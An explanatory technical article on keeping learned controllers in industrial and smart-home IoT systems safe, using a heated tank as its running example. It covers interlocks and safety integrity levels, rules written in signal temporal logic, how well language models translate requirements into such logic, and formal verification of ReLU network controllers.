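# Formal verification and runtime monitoring of AI decisions in autonomous IoT control systems

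## AI decisions in connected control systems, and the safety functions around them

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it to keep it where its operators want it. A room thermostat does this, as do the larger systems that run waterworks, gas plants, production lines and office heating. Engineers call the computers, networks and controllers behind such equipment operational technology (OT). When the sensors and machines also connect to services over the internet, engineers call them the industrial Internet of Things (industrial IoT).

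Learned components now make some of the decisions in these systems. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network, a control policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward), or an agent built on a language model. Nobody wrote the rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and its outputs are probably right but not guaranteed to be. Formal verification and runtime monitoring are used to hold its decisions to explicit rules, the first by proof before the equipment runs and the second by checking while it runs.

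### One decision, from sensor to actuator

In one example, a tank of liquid has an electric heater, a thermometer and an internet connection. Once a minute, a learned component on a remote server selects a heater power from 0 to 10 kW.

A connected control system is built around a control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) divides into sensors, controllers and actuators. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses a control algorithm to calculate a command from the measurement and a setpoint, the value the operators want. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor, carries out the command and changes the process, and the next measurement reflects the change. Loops can also be nested, so that one supplies the setpoint for another, and cycle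 times range from milliseconds to minutes.

The tank's thermometer and heater are wired to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a fixed program and sets actuators in a repeating scan. The learned component runs further away. NIST follows the Industry IoT Consortium in dividing a connected plant into three tiers. The edge tier gathers data from the devices, the platform tier processes the data and forwards commands, and the enterprise tier holds the applications and issues commands. The platform may run on site or in the cloud, and the link to it may cross a mobile network or the public internet.

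A single decision therefore makes a round trip. The thermometer reads 78 °C. The PLC passes the reading to a gateway, which sends it to the platform, where the learned component computes a heater power of 6 kW. The command travels back the same way, and the PLC sets the heater on its next scan. By then the reading is a little old, and any link may have dropped or delayed a message. The PLC is still the last computer before the heater, and its program is fixed, so it is an obvious place for a deterministic check on every command if the designers want one.

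### Where the AI may sit

Most AI in industrial plants does not yet control equipment directly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with counterparts in six other countries, maps uses of AI onto the Purdue model. This standard model divides a plant into levels: field devices (level 0), local controllers such as PLCs (level 1), supervision of a single line (level 2) and of the whole site (level 3), and business networks (levels 4 and 5). At levels 0 to 3, the agencies mostly find predictive models that look for anomalies or forecast maintenance. Some PLCs run small pre-trained models. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, on data exported from the plant.

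Safety depends less on the level than on what stands between the AI's output and the equipment. When the AI only advises, an operator makes the final decision. For example, the screen suggests 3 kW, and the operator decides whether to turn the heater down. This is a real check, but CISA warns that it weakens over time, because operators who rely on the system can lose their manual skills and miss whatever the AI misses.

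When an AI chooses setpoints, a conventional control algorithm in the PLC works out how to reach them. If the AI sets a target of 80 °C, for example, the PLC calculates the power needed. The PLC can reject a setpoint of 95 °C with a one-line range check. However, a setpoint within the permitted range does not guarantee that the temperature will stay within it, because a badly tuned control loop can overshoot the target.

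When the AI drives the actuator directly, there is no longer a buffer between its decisions and the equipment. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents now directly and autonomously control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Payne (2025) reports in *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* that the company built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it, and evaluated their reliability and validity. Only then did it integrate them with the plant's production control system, in three phases that ended with autonomous control of the core process. This is the vendor's account, and testing in a simulator covers only the situations the simulator reproduces. Still, it shows that direct AI control of industrial equipment is a practical question. CISA advises caution with such systems because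 problems can escalate before an operator notices them.

An AI is deepest in the control system when it writes or alters the control program. Today this AI is usually a language-model agent. A mistake in the program runs on every scan instead of lasting only until the next command, and the edit that introduces it may also delete the check that would have caught it. For this case, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person has to step in. The key switch on the front of many controllers is a simpler defence. NIST advises plants to leave PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is actively programming them.

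### The tank in numbers

A small model is enough to carry the calculations. Let T be the tank temperature in °C and u the heater power in kW. One minute later the temperature is

T(next) = 0.9T + 2 + 1.5u + d

where d is a disturbance, such as a draught or a slug of cold inflow, of at most 0.5 °C either way. Each kilowatt adds 1.5 °C a minute. The first two terms describe the tank losing heat to a room at 20 °C: with the heater off and no disturbance, 20 is the only temperature that reproduces itself. Suppose that above 90 °C the liquid gives off a toxic vapour, so that T must stay at or below 90.

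Holding the tank at 80 °C takes a steady 4 kW. The heater can deliver 10 kW, and at full power the temperature would settle near 170 °C. Starting from room temperature, full power carries the tank past 90 °C in the sixth minute. Starting from 80 °C, the tank reaches 89 °C after one minute and about 97 °C after two. At one decision a minute, a learned component that is right 999 times in 1,000 makes a wrong choice more than once a day. Most wrong choices would do no harm, but two large ones in a row at the wrong moment would.

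### The safety function

Process engineers had this problem long before AI, because ordinary controllers fail and operators make mistakes. They added a second, simpler system whose only purpose is to prevent accidents. The vocabulary for such systems comes largely from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's base standard for safety that depends on electronics and software.

The definitions part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) defines "hazard" as a potential source of harm, and "risk" as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. On the tank, the hazard is the vapour. A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the hazard cannot occur. IEC warns that some equipment is safe only as long as something keeps controlling it. Switching off a drone in flight, for example, does not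 make it safe. For the tank, "heater off" is a working safe state, because any temperature up to 90 °C then falls within a minute to at most 0.9 × 90 + 2 + 0.5 = 83.5 °C and keeps falling towards room temperature.

A safety function automatically brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a named hazard. It is often an interlock, which is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds, such as "If T is above 80.5 °C, force the heater off."

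Where an interlock runs matters as much as the rule it enforces. NIST describes the usual arrangement in chemical plants and refineries, a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and final switch or valve. This system is often fully independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure of one does not impair the other. Plants used to keep the two physically separate and unconnected. Some newer products combine them or let them communicate, though the safety part must still meet its own standard. For the tank, independence would mean a second thermometer, a small separate logic unit, and a contactor in the heater's power supply that neither the PLC nor the learned component can close. If the interlock were instead a few lines of PLC code reading the same thermometer as everything else, it would be exposed to common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a component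 and its checker. A thermometer stuck at 60 °C would lead the AI to heat the tank and would also keep the interlock from detecting that the tank was too hot.

Any safety function can fail, so IEC 61508 grades the reliability a function must have by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The standard defines each level on two scales.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
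|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A dangerous failure, unlike a false trip, leaves the function unable to act when it must. The first scale suits functions that must act once a year or less. The second suits functions that must act more often or continuously. On that scale, 10⁻⁶ per hour is one dangerous failure in about 114 years of operation.

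Suppose the ordinary controller would overheat the tank once in ten years. A SIL 2 interlock fails on fewer than one demand in 100, so with both in place the tank overheats less than once in 1,000 years. If a learned component replaces the controller and pushes the tank to its limit every day, the interlock has to be rated by dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per demand, and the old calculation no longer holds. Changing the controller can therefore invalidate a safety case even when the safety equipment stays the same.

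For a single system, IEC sets the lowest permissible failure targets at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, which it considers about the best that relatively complex electronics can achieve. It also acknowledges that systematic failures, which come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions do, generally cannot be assigned a probability. For these the standard prescribes methods of work, and a manufacturer that has met all the requirements may treat the target as achieved. A trained network's errors are much more like design mistakes than hardware wear, which is one reason a SIL for the network itself is so hard to support. The 2010 edition is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for its successor. IEC closed voting on the new hardware part on 13 November 2026, and a draft of the definitions part, IEC's *Functional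 safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for artificial intelligence.

### Proving, monitoring and enforcing

A good test score for the learned component does not show that the tank is safe. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, stays within its limits or fails safely in unforeseen conditions. In addition to testing, they rely on verification, monitoring and enforcement. People often confuse these three methods, though they are very different, as the tank example shows.

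Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a rule for every input in a stated range. For example, it can prove that the tank temperature T never exceeds 90 °C if the interlock forces the heater off above 80.5 °C. If T is at or below 80.5, the next temperature is at most 0.9 × 80.5 + 2 + 15 + 0.5 = 89.95, even with full power and the worst disturbance. If T is between 80.5 and 90, the heater is off and the next temperature is at most 83.5. A tank that starts at or below 90 °C therefore remains so at every later minute. This proof doesn't depend on how the learned component works, and it covers every sequence of commands the component could send, whereas testing covers only the sequences that were run.

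A runtime monitor is a program that checks the rule while the tank runs, using the trace, the time-stamped record of measured temperatures and commands. It needs only read access and does not intervene. If the temperature reaches 91 °C, it raises an alarm, but by then the vapour is already in the room. Unlike a proof, a monitor can detect that the tank no longer matches the model, for instance because the temperature is climbing while the heater is supposedly off.

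Enforcement means blocking, changing or replacing a command to uphold the rule. It needs authority over the actuator, and it can be wrong. An engineer in a hurry might set the interlock to trip above 90 °C because that is the limit. At exactly 90 °C, the interlock would then allow a full-power command, and the tank could reach 98.5 °C a minute later. The engineer can get the correct setting, 80.5 °C, from the proof.

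A learned controller, a runtime monitor and a verified safe controller work best together. Zheng and colleagues propose running the learned controller under the monitor and having the safe controller take over when the monitor detects danger. Their proposal is a research agenda, and the hard work of writing the rules and matching the models to real plants has yet to be done.

In theory, then, one fixed rule keeps this tank below its limit whatever the learned component proposes. But the interlock also forbids holding the tank at 85 °C, which a steady 4.3 kW would do safely. The proof also assumes that the thermometer reads the true temperature, the reading is fresh, the equation and the half-degree bound are correct, the heater switches off when told to, and no command reaches it by another route. Real devices eventually violate each of these assumptions. Can fixed rules still make such a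 device safe, whatever the AI proposes, and leave it enough freedom to be useful?

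## Writing safety rules that a machine can check

A fixed rule protects the tank only if it is the right rule. The 90 °C limit came from a known hazard, and the 80.5 °C trip point came from a calculation. On a real plant, engineers first have to find the hazards, then state each rule precisely enough for a program to check whether it is kept or broken.

### From a hazard to a rule

At process plants, a team commonly begins with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The team goes through the design part by part and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each combination that could occur, it records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. On the tank, "more temperature" could result from a bad command, a thermometer that reads low or a contactor stuck closed. The consequence is toxic vapour, so the team writes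 the rule "T never exceeds 90 °C".

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts take each command and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long. For example, full heater power is dangerous when the tank is above 80.5 °C, so the interlock forbids full power above that temperature. The method suits learned components because it covers commands that cause harm even when no part has failed.

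In *Soteria*, Celik, McDaniel and Tan (2018) derived rules for smart homes from use and misuse cases. They listed things that people value, such as a garage door, then specified how each should normally work and which uses to forbid. They concede that finding the right rules is often more art than science.

Many of the resulting rules take one of four forms: a limit on one measured quantity, an interlock, a required order of events, or a response within a deadline.

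### The rules in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about how measured quantities may change over time. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, define a version for measurements taken at regular steps. Its building blocks are comparisons such as T ≤ 90, which "and", "or", "not" and "if–then" (written →) can combine. Two operators add time:

- G[a,b] φ, "always", is true now if φ is true at every step from a to b steps ahead.
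- F[a,b] φ, "eventually within", is true now if φ is true at one or more of those steps.

Without an interval, each operator covers the whole future. A third operator, U for "until", expresses order. If the tank also has a float switch that shows when it is full, the four forms look like this, with one step per minute:

| Form | Rule for the tank | In STL |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The temperature never exceeds 90 °C | G (T ≤ 90) |
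| Interlock | Above 80.5 °C the heater is off | G (T > 80.5 → u = 0) |
| Order | The heater stays off until the tank is full | (u = 0) U full |
| Response | Whenever T exceeds 85 °C, heater power falls below 2 kW within two minutes | G (T > 85 → F[0,2] (u < 2)) |

Small choices in these formulas can change what a rule requires. The standard "until" also requires that the tank eventually becomes full, so a tank that stays empty and cold breaks the rule. Engineers who don't mean that need the variant called "weak until". In the response rule, the word "falls" is ambiguous. If the heater is already at 1 kW when the tank passes 85 °C, "falls" could mean that the power has to rise and fall again. The formula in the table requires only that the power be low. Ye and colleagues follow the same convention in their test set, where they label a phrase such as "drops below" as an event only when the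 requirement explicitly describes a crossing.

A verdict of kept or broken doesn't show how close the tank came to the limit, so STL also defines a robustness value, which is positive when the trace keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. For T ≤ 90, the robustness at one moment is the margin, 90 − T. "Always" takes the smallest value over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

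Suppose the tank runs without its interlock, and the thermometer records 80, 86, 89.5 and 84 °C at minutes 0 to 3. These readings are 10, 4, 0.5 and 6 degrees below the limit, so the rule "always T ≤ 90" has a robustness of 0.5, the smallest margin. The readings satisfy the rule, but the tank would have broken it if the thermometer read more than half a degree too low at minute 2.

Over the same minutes the heater power was 8, 6.7, 1 and 4 kW. The temperature exceeds 85 °C at minutes 1 and 2, and the power falls to 1 kW by minute 2, so the trace also satisfies the response rule. To calculate its robustness, we treat "if A then B" as "not A, or B". At minute 1 the value is the larger of 85 − 86 = −1 and the best power margin in the next two minutes, 2 − 1 = 1. No other minute gives a lower value, so the robustness is 1. This value is in kilowatts and the earlier 0.5 was in degrees, so engineers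 have to choose a scale to compare them.

A tank can satisfy the response rule and still overheat. From 86 °C, one minute at full power takes the tank to 94.4 °C, and cutting the power then still meets the deadline. Shortening the deadline would not help, because the rule does not yet apply at exactly 85 °C, and one minute at full power from there takes the tank to 93.5 °C. Of the rules in the table, only the interlock guarantees that the temperature stays within the limit, as the earlier proof showed.

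### Safety and liveness

Logicians divide rules by form into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The bad thing need not be an injury, so "the lamp never flickers" is also a safety property.

The difference determines what a finite trace can prove. One reading of 91 °C permanently breaks "always T ≤ 90", but no finite trace can confirm that rule, because the next reading might be 91. One reading of 60 °C confirms "eventually T reaches 60", but no finite trace can refute it, because a cold tank might still warm up later. A finite trace can neither confirm nor refute some rules, such as "T returns to at least 60 °C again and again", written G F (T ≥ 60). Whatever the tank has done so far, one possible future keeps this rule and another breaks it.

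A rule that a monitor will evaluate during operation usually needs a deadline, so that the monitor can detect a violation after a finite number of readings. For example, G F[0,30] (T ≥ 60) fails as soon as 31 readings in a row are below 60 °C, which makes it a safety property in the logician's sense.

Designers can't drop liveness, because a heater that never switches on satisfies "always T ≤ 90". *TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) gives household examples of liveness rules: setting the heater to 28 °C in a cold room must bring the room to 28 °C, and the video of a break-in must eventually reach the cloud.

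### Conflicting rules in connected homes

Smart home platforms such as Samsung SmartThings let residents install automations of the form "if this happens, do that". People write these small control programs independently, and researchers have asked whether a home's automations together obey a set of safety rules.

*Soteria*, an early formal verification tool, reads an app's source code and builds a model of the states its devices can be in. A model checker then searches every path through the model for one that breaks a rule. To keep the search small, the tool merges values that make no difference to the app. For example, it reduces 45 possible thermostat settings to two: the one the app uses and all the others. Celik and colleagues checked 65 SmartThings apps against 35 rules. Nine apps broke ten of the rules, and all nine came from users rather than from the official, vetted collection.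 The team then examined 28 groups of apps that might be used in the same home, and three groups broke 11 rules between them. In one group, changing the home's mode switched off the smoke detector and the security system.

A year later, *IoTGuard* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) applied the check while apps were running. The tool rewrites each app so that a central service must approve its actions before they happen. The service caught all 12 violations in a set of 20 deliberately flawed apps. In a simulated home with 65 market apps, it enforced 11 policies and blocked 16 unsafe or unwanted states, in six SmartThings apps and five from the web service IFTTT. In a typical conflict between two sensible apps, one opens the water valve to feed the sprinklers during a fire, and the other closes it when it detects water on the floor.

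Later work added time and physics to the models. Yu and Liu point out that an automation may act minutes after its trigger, and that several can run at once. Their model includes both, and with it they found 533 violations in 1,108 market apps. One of their examples resembles the tank. An automation should cut power to a heater when the room passes 25 °C, but someone has assigned it the outlet that powers the temperature sensor's hub. It cuts power to the hub instead, so the sensor stops reporting and a second automation that should switch the heater off at a higher temperature never runs.

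*TAPFixer* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) repairs such faults. It negates the rule and searches for behaviour that violates the negation, because such behaviour shows what a correct automation would do. For the rule "if no one is home, the heater is off", the search finds a path on which the heater switches off as the resident leaves, and the tool turns that step into a patch. On 1,177 automations and 53 rules, it repaired 86.65% of the faults it had found.

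All these methods depend on the physical links that someone has put into the model. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a robot vacuum that sets off a motion sensor in the hall. A second automation takes the motion as a sign that somebody is home, and a third then unlocks the front door, although the flat is empty. None of the three automations mentions the others. The team tested a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 203 automations in 70 simulated apartments, having labelled 88 of the automations as conflicting. It found 42 of the 88 from the text of the automations alone and 70 when given a map of which devices affect which sensors. With seven worked examples added to the map, it found 79 and raised no false alarms. It still missed nine, whereas a model checker finds every conflict that its model covers.

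These figures show that checking rules one at a time is not enough. They don't measure how often real homes are unsafe, because the researchers chose the app groups and built the test homes themselves.

### Language models as translators

Few plant engineers write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate plain-language requirements into it. Most tests use linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until" but works with true-or-false statements and has no clock times.

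In the newest results, language models translate simple instructions into temporal logic well but make more errors on unfamiliar nested structures. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 97.2% of commands for a mine rover, 91.0% of instructions for another robot, and 74.0% of sentences with unfamiliar nested structures. GPT-6 Astra was at most 2.5 percentage points behind on each. The team also built a small translator that answers fixed questions about an instruction and assembles the formula from the answers. It runs on a Raspberry Pi and always produces well-formed formulas, but one in five of its formulas for the second robot was wrong.

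Requirements from real software documents are messier. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six somewhat older models translate 15 of them five times each. This produced 450 formulas, and each model got between 63% and 83% of its formulas right. Only two errors were in syntax. Far more often, the formula left out part of the requirement (32 cases) or used a badly defined basic statement (29 cases). In 23 cases, the formula could be true in a situation that violates the requirement.

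That last kind is the most dangerous in a safety rule. For example, the requirement "the AI may heat the tank, except above 80.5 °C" could plausibly be mistranslated as "always, if T ≤ 80.5, heating is allowed". At 86 °C the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whatever the heater does. The correct version is "always, if T > 80.5, heating is not allowed". Newcomb and Ochoa found this reversal across models for one requirement about a manual override, and only 17% of the translations of that requirement were correct.

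The word "unless" also causes errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of 112 aerospace requirements, reports that models read it as a simple "if not" when it meant "until". With that reading, the tank rule "after a trip the heater stays off unless an operator resets it" would allow the heater to run only during the minute in which the operator presses the button.

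STL adds numbers, units and deadlines. "Within half an hour" has to become 1,800 seconds, and "10,000 ft" 3,048 metres. Ye and colleagues had people judge 100 translations from English by each of several systems. Claude Opus 4.7 and the team's own much smaller model, which uses a calculator for arithmetic, each got 53% right. The large models' typical errors were inventing operators, mishandling conversions and picking the wrong signal. Opus 4.7 is older than the models that Schön and colleagues tested, so the difference in logic alone doesn't explain the gap between 53% and 91%.

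These error rates mean that every translation needs validation. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that engineers cannot trust model-written rules without checking them. Zheng and colleagues list five checks: correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability (at least one trace satisfies the rule), a link to the original requirement, and agreement with the system's observed behaviour. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) automates part of this work with a verification filter and a repair step.

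The reversed heating rule could pass all five checks because it is well-formed, satisfiable, and true on every trace of normal operation. To catch it, someone has to supply a trace that should break the rule, such as 86 °C with the heater at 10 kW, and notice that the formula comes out true. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend inspecting every "if–then" by hand, using the model's explanation and a tool that draws formulas as timelines. An engineer could also obtain two independent translations and have a program test whether they are equivalent. If they differ, the program can produce a trace on which they disagree, which someone can judge without knowing logic.

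### A door and a heater

Translating requirements perfectly doesn't remove contradictions between them. One rule in *Soteria* is that the door must be locked whenever the user is away. Another is that the door must not lock while there is smoke in the home. Taken literally, the two rules conflict when a fire starts in an empty house.

A lock that always opens from the inside resolves the clash between the fire and intruder rules, since it lets people escape a fire without letting intruders in. The rule then needs two variables, "opens from inside" and "opens from outside", instead of just "locked". Giving fire priority would also resolve the clash, but burnt toast or a burglar with a smoke can would then open the door. Firefighters still need a way in, which requires a separate decision.

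The heater has a similar problem if the tank holds a water-based liquid and stands in a shed at −10 °C. With the room term in the tank equation changed from 2 to −1, a tank at 80 °C with its heater off reaches freezing point in about 21 minutes, so "heater off" is a safe state only for a limited time. Many industrial trips stay in force until a person resets them, and here such a trip would prevent toxic vapour but let the pipes freeze and burst.

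Two rules on the same thermometer solve this. The heater must be off above 80.5 °C and must deliver at least 2 kW below 5 °C. These ranges don't overlap, so the rules never conflict. In the worst case, the heater is off at exactly 5 °C and the disturbance takes away another half degree, so the tank cools to 0.9 × 5 − 1 − 0.5 = 3 °C in one minute. The heater then warms it to at least 0.9 × 3 − 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 4.2 °C. Between the two thresholds, the learned component can set any heater power.

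The conflict returns if the frost rule uses a second thermometer on an outside pipe. With the tank at 85 °C and the pipe at 2 °C, one rule requires zero power and the other requires at least 2 kW. A solver can find such cases before installation by searching for a state in which no command satisfies every rule, but it can't determine which rule should take priority. Here the vapour endangers people while the frost endangers only property, so the heater should stay off and the pipe should get its own heating cable.

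### Moving the error into the rule

An obvious objection to rule-based checking is that operators must now trust whoever wrote the rules instead of the learned component, and a rule can be wrong for a particular home. When Celik and colleagues asked SmartThings users about apps that had failed the checks, some replied that they wanted the behaviour. One used a flood sensor to sound the alarm when there was no water, as a reminder to water the Christmas tree. Another said that lights switching on and off in an empty house could make it look occupied.

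A short rule is much easier to get right than a neural network. The tank's interlock has one threshold and one action. A chemist can confirm that the vapour appears above 90 °C, an engineer can repeat the calculation that gives 80.5 °C, and a technician can test the trip on both sides of the threshold. Retraining the learned component doesn't alter the rule, so the review remains valid as long as the tank doesn't change.

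This reply is convincing for one interlock but less so for a large rule set. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, and some conflicts, like the one that began with the robot vacuum, involve three rules and a physical link that nobody wrote down. Software can search the written rules for contradictions, but this doesn't reveal hazards that the analysis missed. For example, a hot-water tank held at 40 °C would satisfy the limit, the interlock and the response rule, but Legionella bacteria could multiply inside it.

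## Proving properties of a neural network controller before deployment

The interlock keeps the tank safe with any learned component, but it also rules out some temperatures that the heater could hold safely. When the component is a neural network, engineers can also try to prove that the network itself never produces a dangerous command. This is possible because the network's weights stay fixed after training, which makes it an ordinary mathematical function.

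### What a verifier has to show

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual statement of the problem. Let Φ be a network that turns one list of numbers into another, X a set of inputs and S a set of unsafe outputs. The verifier has to show that Φ(x) lies outside S for every x in X.

For the tank, the input is the temperature T and the output is the heater power u. A suitable rule is "for every T from 80.5 to 90 °C, u is at most 4.3 kW". In the worst case, the tank starts at 90 °C and a minute later is at 0.9 × 90 + 2 + 1.5 × 4.3 + 0.5 = 89.95 °C. At or below 80.5 °C, even full power is safe, as the interlock proof showed. A network that follows this rule therefore keeps the tank within its limit without an interlock. The rule also allows the network to hold the tank at 84 °C with a steady 4.27 kW, which the interlock would prevent.

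A verifier checks whether a network obeys a rule and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the rule holds whenever the result is "true", and complete if the result is "true" whenever the rule holds. An incomplete verifier may waste time by failing to approve a safe network, but an unsound one may approve a dangerous network.

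### Turning neurons into constraints

Most verification methods assume a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The smallest possible tank controller has one such neuron:

u = ReLU(44 − 0.5T)

It delivers 4 kW at 80 °C, less when the tank is hotter, and nothing from 88 °C upwards.

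The sum inside a neuron is linear, and the ReLU adds only a choice between two linear cases. Either z ≤ 0 and the output y is 0, or z ≥ 0 and y = z. If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number h, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 can express the choice:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

With a = 1 these inequalities force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. Engineers give a solver the inequalities for every neuron, the input range, and the opposite of the rule, here u > 4.3. If the solver shows that no values satisfy them all, it has proved the rule. If it finds values that do, they include an input that breaks the rule, which the engineers can confirm by running the network on it.

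Proving a property of a neural network is difficult because there are so many cases to check. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most of these in bulk, but the general problem is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every network, although nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

Verifying a neural network can be hard because networks can encode hard logic puzzles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes how Edoardo Manino turned 3-SAT puzzles into ReLU networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means choosing values for v true-or-false variables that satisfy all c clauses. The matching network has v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs. One output reaches 1 if the inputs solve the puzzle, and the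 other becomes positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out values that are neither true nor false. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and 3-SAT is NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, however, and four tools in the competition solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles.

### Bounds and branches

Bound propagation avoids checking the cases separately by carrying a range of values through the network. For the one-neuron controller, T from 80.5 to 90 gives a z between −1 and 3.75, so u lies between 0 and 3.75. This whole range is below 4.3, which proves the rule.

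Ranges become too wide when neurons share an input. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

The output is the distance between x and 0.5, so it never exceeds 0.5. Suppose the rule is "the output is at most 0.7". Each sum inside the brackets lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5, and adding the two ranges gives an output of at most 1. The rule is true, but these bounds cannot prove it because they allow both neurons to reach 0.5 at the same time, although one reaches it only at x = 1 and the other only at x = 0.

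Splitting the input range at x = 0.5 solves this. From 0 to 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 0.5, so their sum is at most 0.5. From 0.5 to 1, the roles are reversed and the bound is the same. The two halves cover every input, which proves the rule.

Better bounds can prove the property without the split. Between z = −0.5 and z = 0.5, ReLU never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.25. This line is 0.5x for the first neuron and 0.5 − 0.5x for the second. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 0.5. Keeping the bounds as formulas in x, rather than as plain numbers, preserves the information that both neurons depend on the same x. The lines still overestimate the output at x = 0.5, where they add up to 0.5 but the true output is 0. In a deep network, such gaps build up from layer to layer.

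A branch-and-bound tool computes bounds on the network's output for the whole input set and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem, either by dividing an input range or by treating one neuron's active and inactive cases separately, and computes new bounds for each part. It drops the parts it has proved and splits the rest again, while a separate search looks for counterexamples. Once every neuron in a part is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear there and a solver can decide the property exactly. Because the parts are independent, a graphics processor can handle thousands of them at once.

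### How large a network the tools can handle

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extended the simplex algorithm, which solves linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the encounter, and five outputs, one per advisory. Their checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

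The same networks are now an easy test for verification tools. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved them all, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

Participation in the competition grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to 13 tools in 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor and solved 3,164 problems (94%). Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 (92%). PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79% and 78%.

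The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, as some of the winner's results show:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-flow predictions for electricity grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
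| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table was easier to verify than transformers a thousandth of its size. Some of its problems change only a single pixel, whereas a transformer multiplies quantities that all vary at once, and linear bounds on those products are loose. The organisers of the transformer test had also removed the problems that simple bounds could already prove.

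These results are encouraging for verifying plant controllers, which usually have few inputs and a few thousand parameters. The control-task certificates are more demanding than typical image problems in one respect, because the rule has to hold over the whole permitted range of states, not only near some sample inputs.

Verifiers, like other programs, contain bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from another tool, nnenum, and one from the winner. They can expose a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, and a plant that runs a single verifier has no such check. Running two independent tools is an easy precaution. A better one, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

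### The network and the plant together

A proof about the network's output covers one decision. This is enough for the tank, because under the rule any temperature up to 90 °C is still at most 90 °C a minute later, and the same argument applies every minute. Control engineers call a set of states invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it. Many machines need a more complex argument. A car may be at a safe distance from the one ahead but already closing too fast to stop, so its safety depends on a series of decisions and on how the car responds to each.

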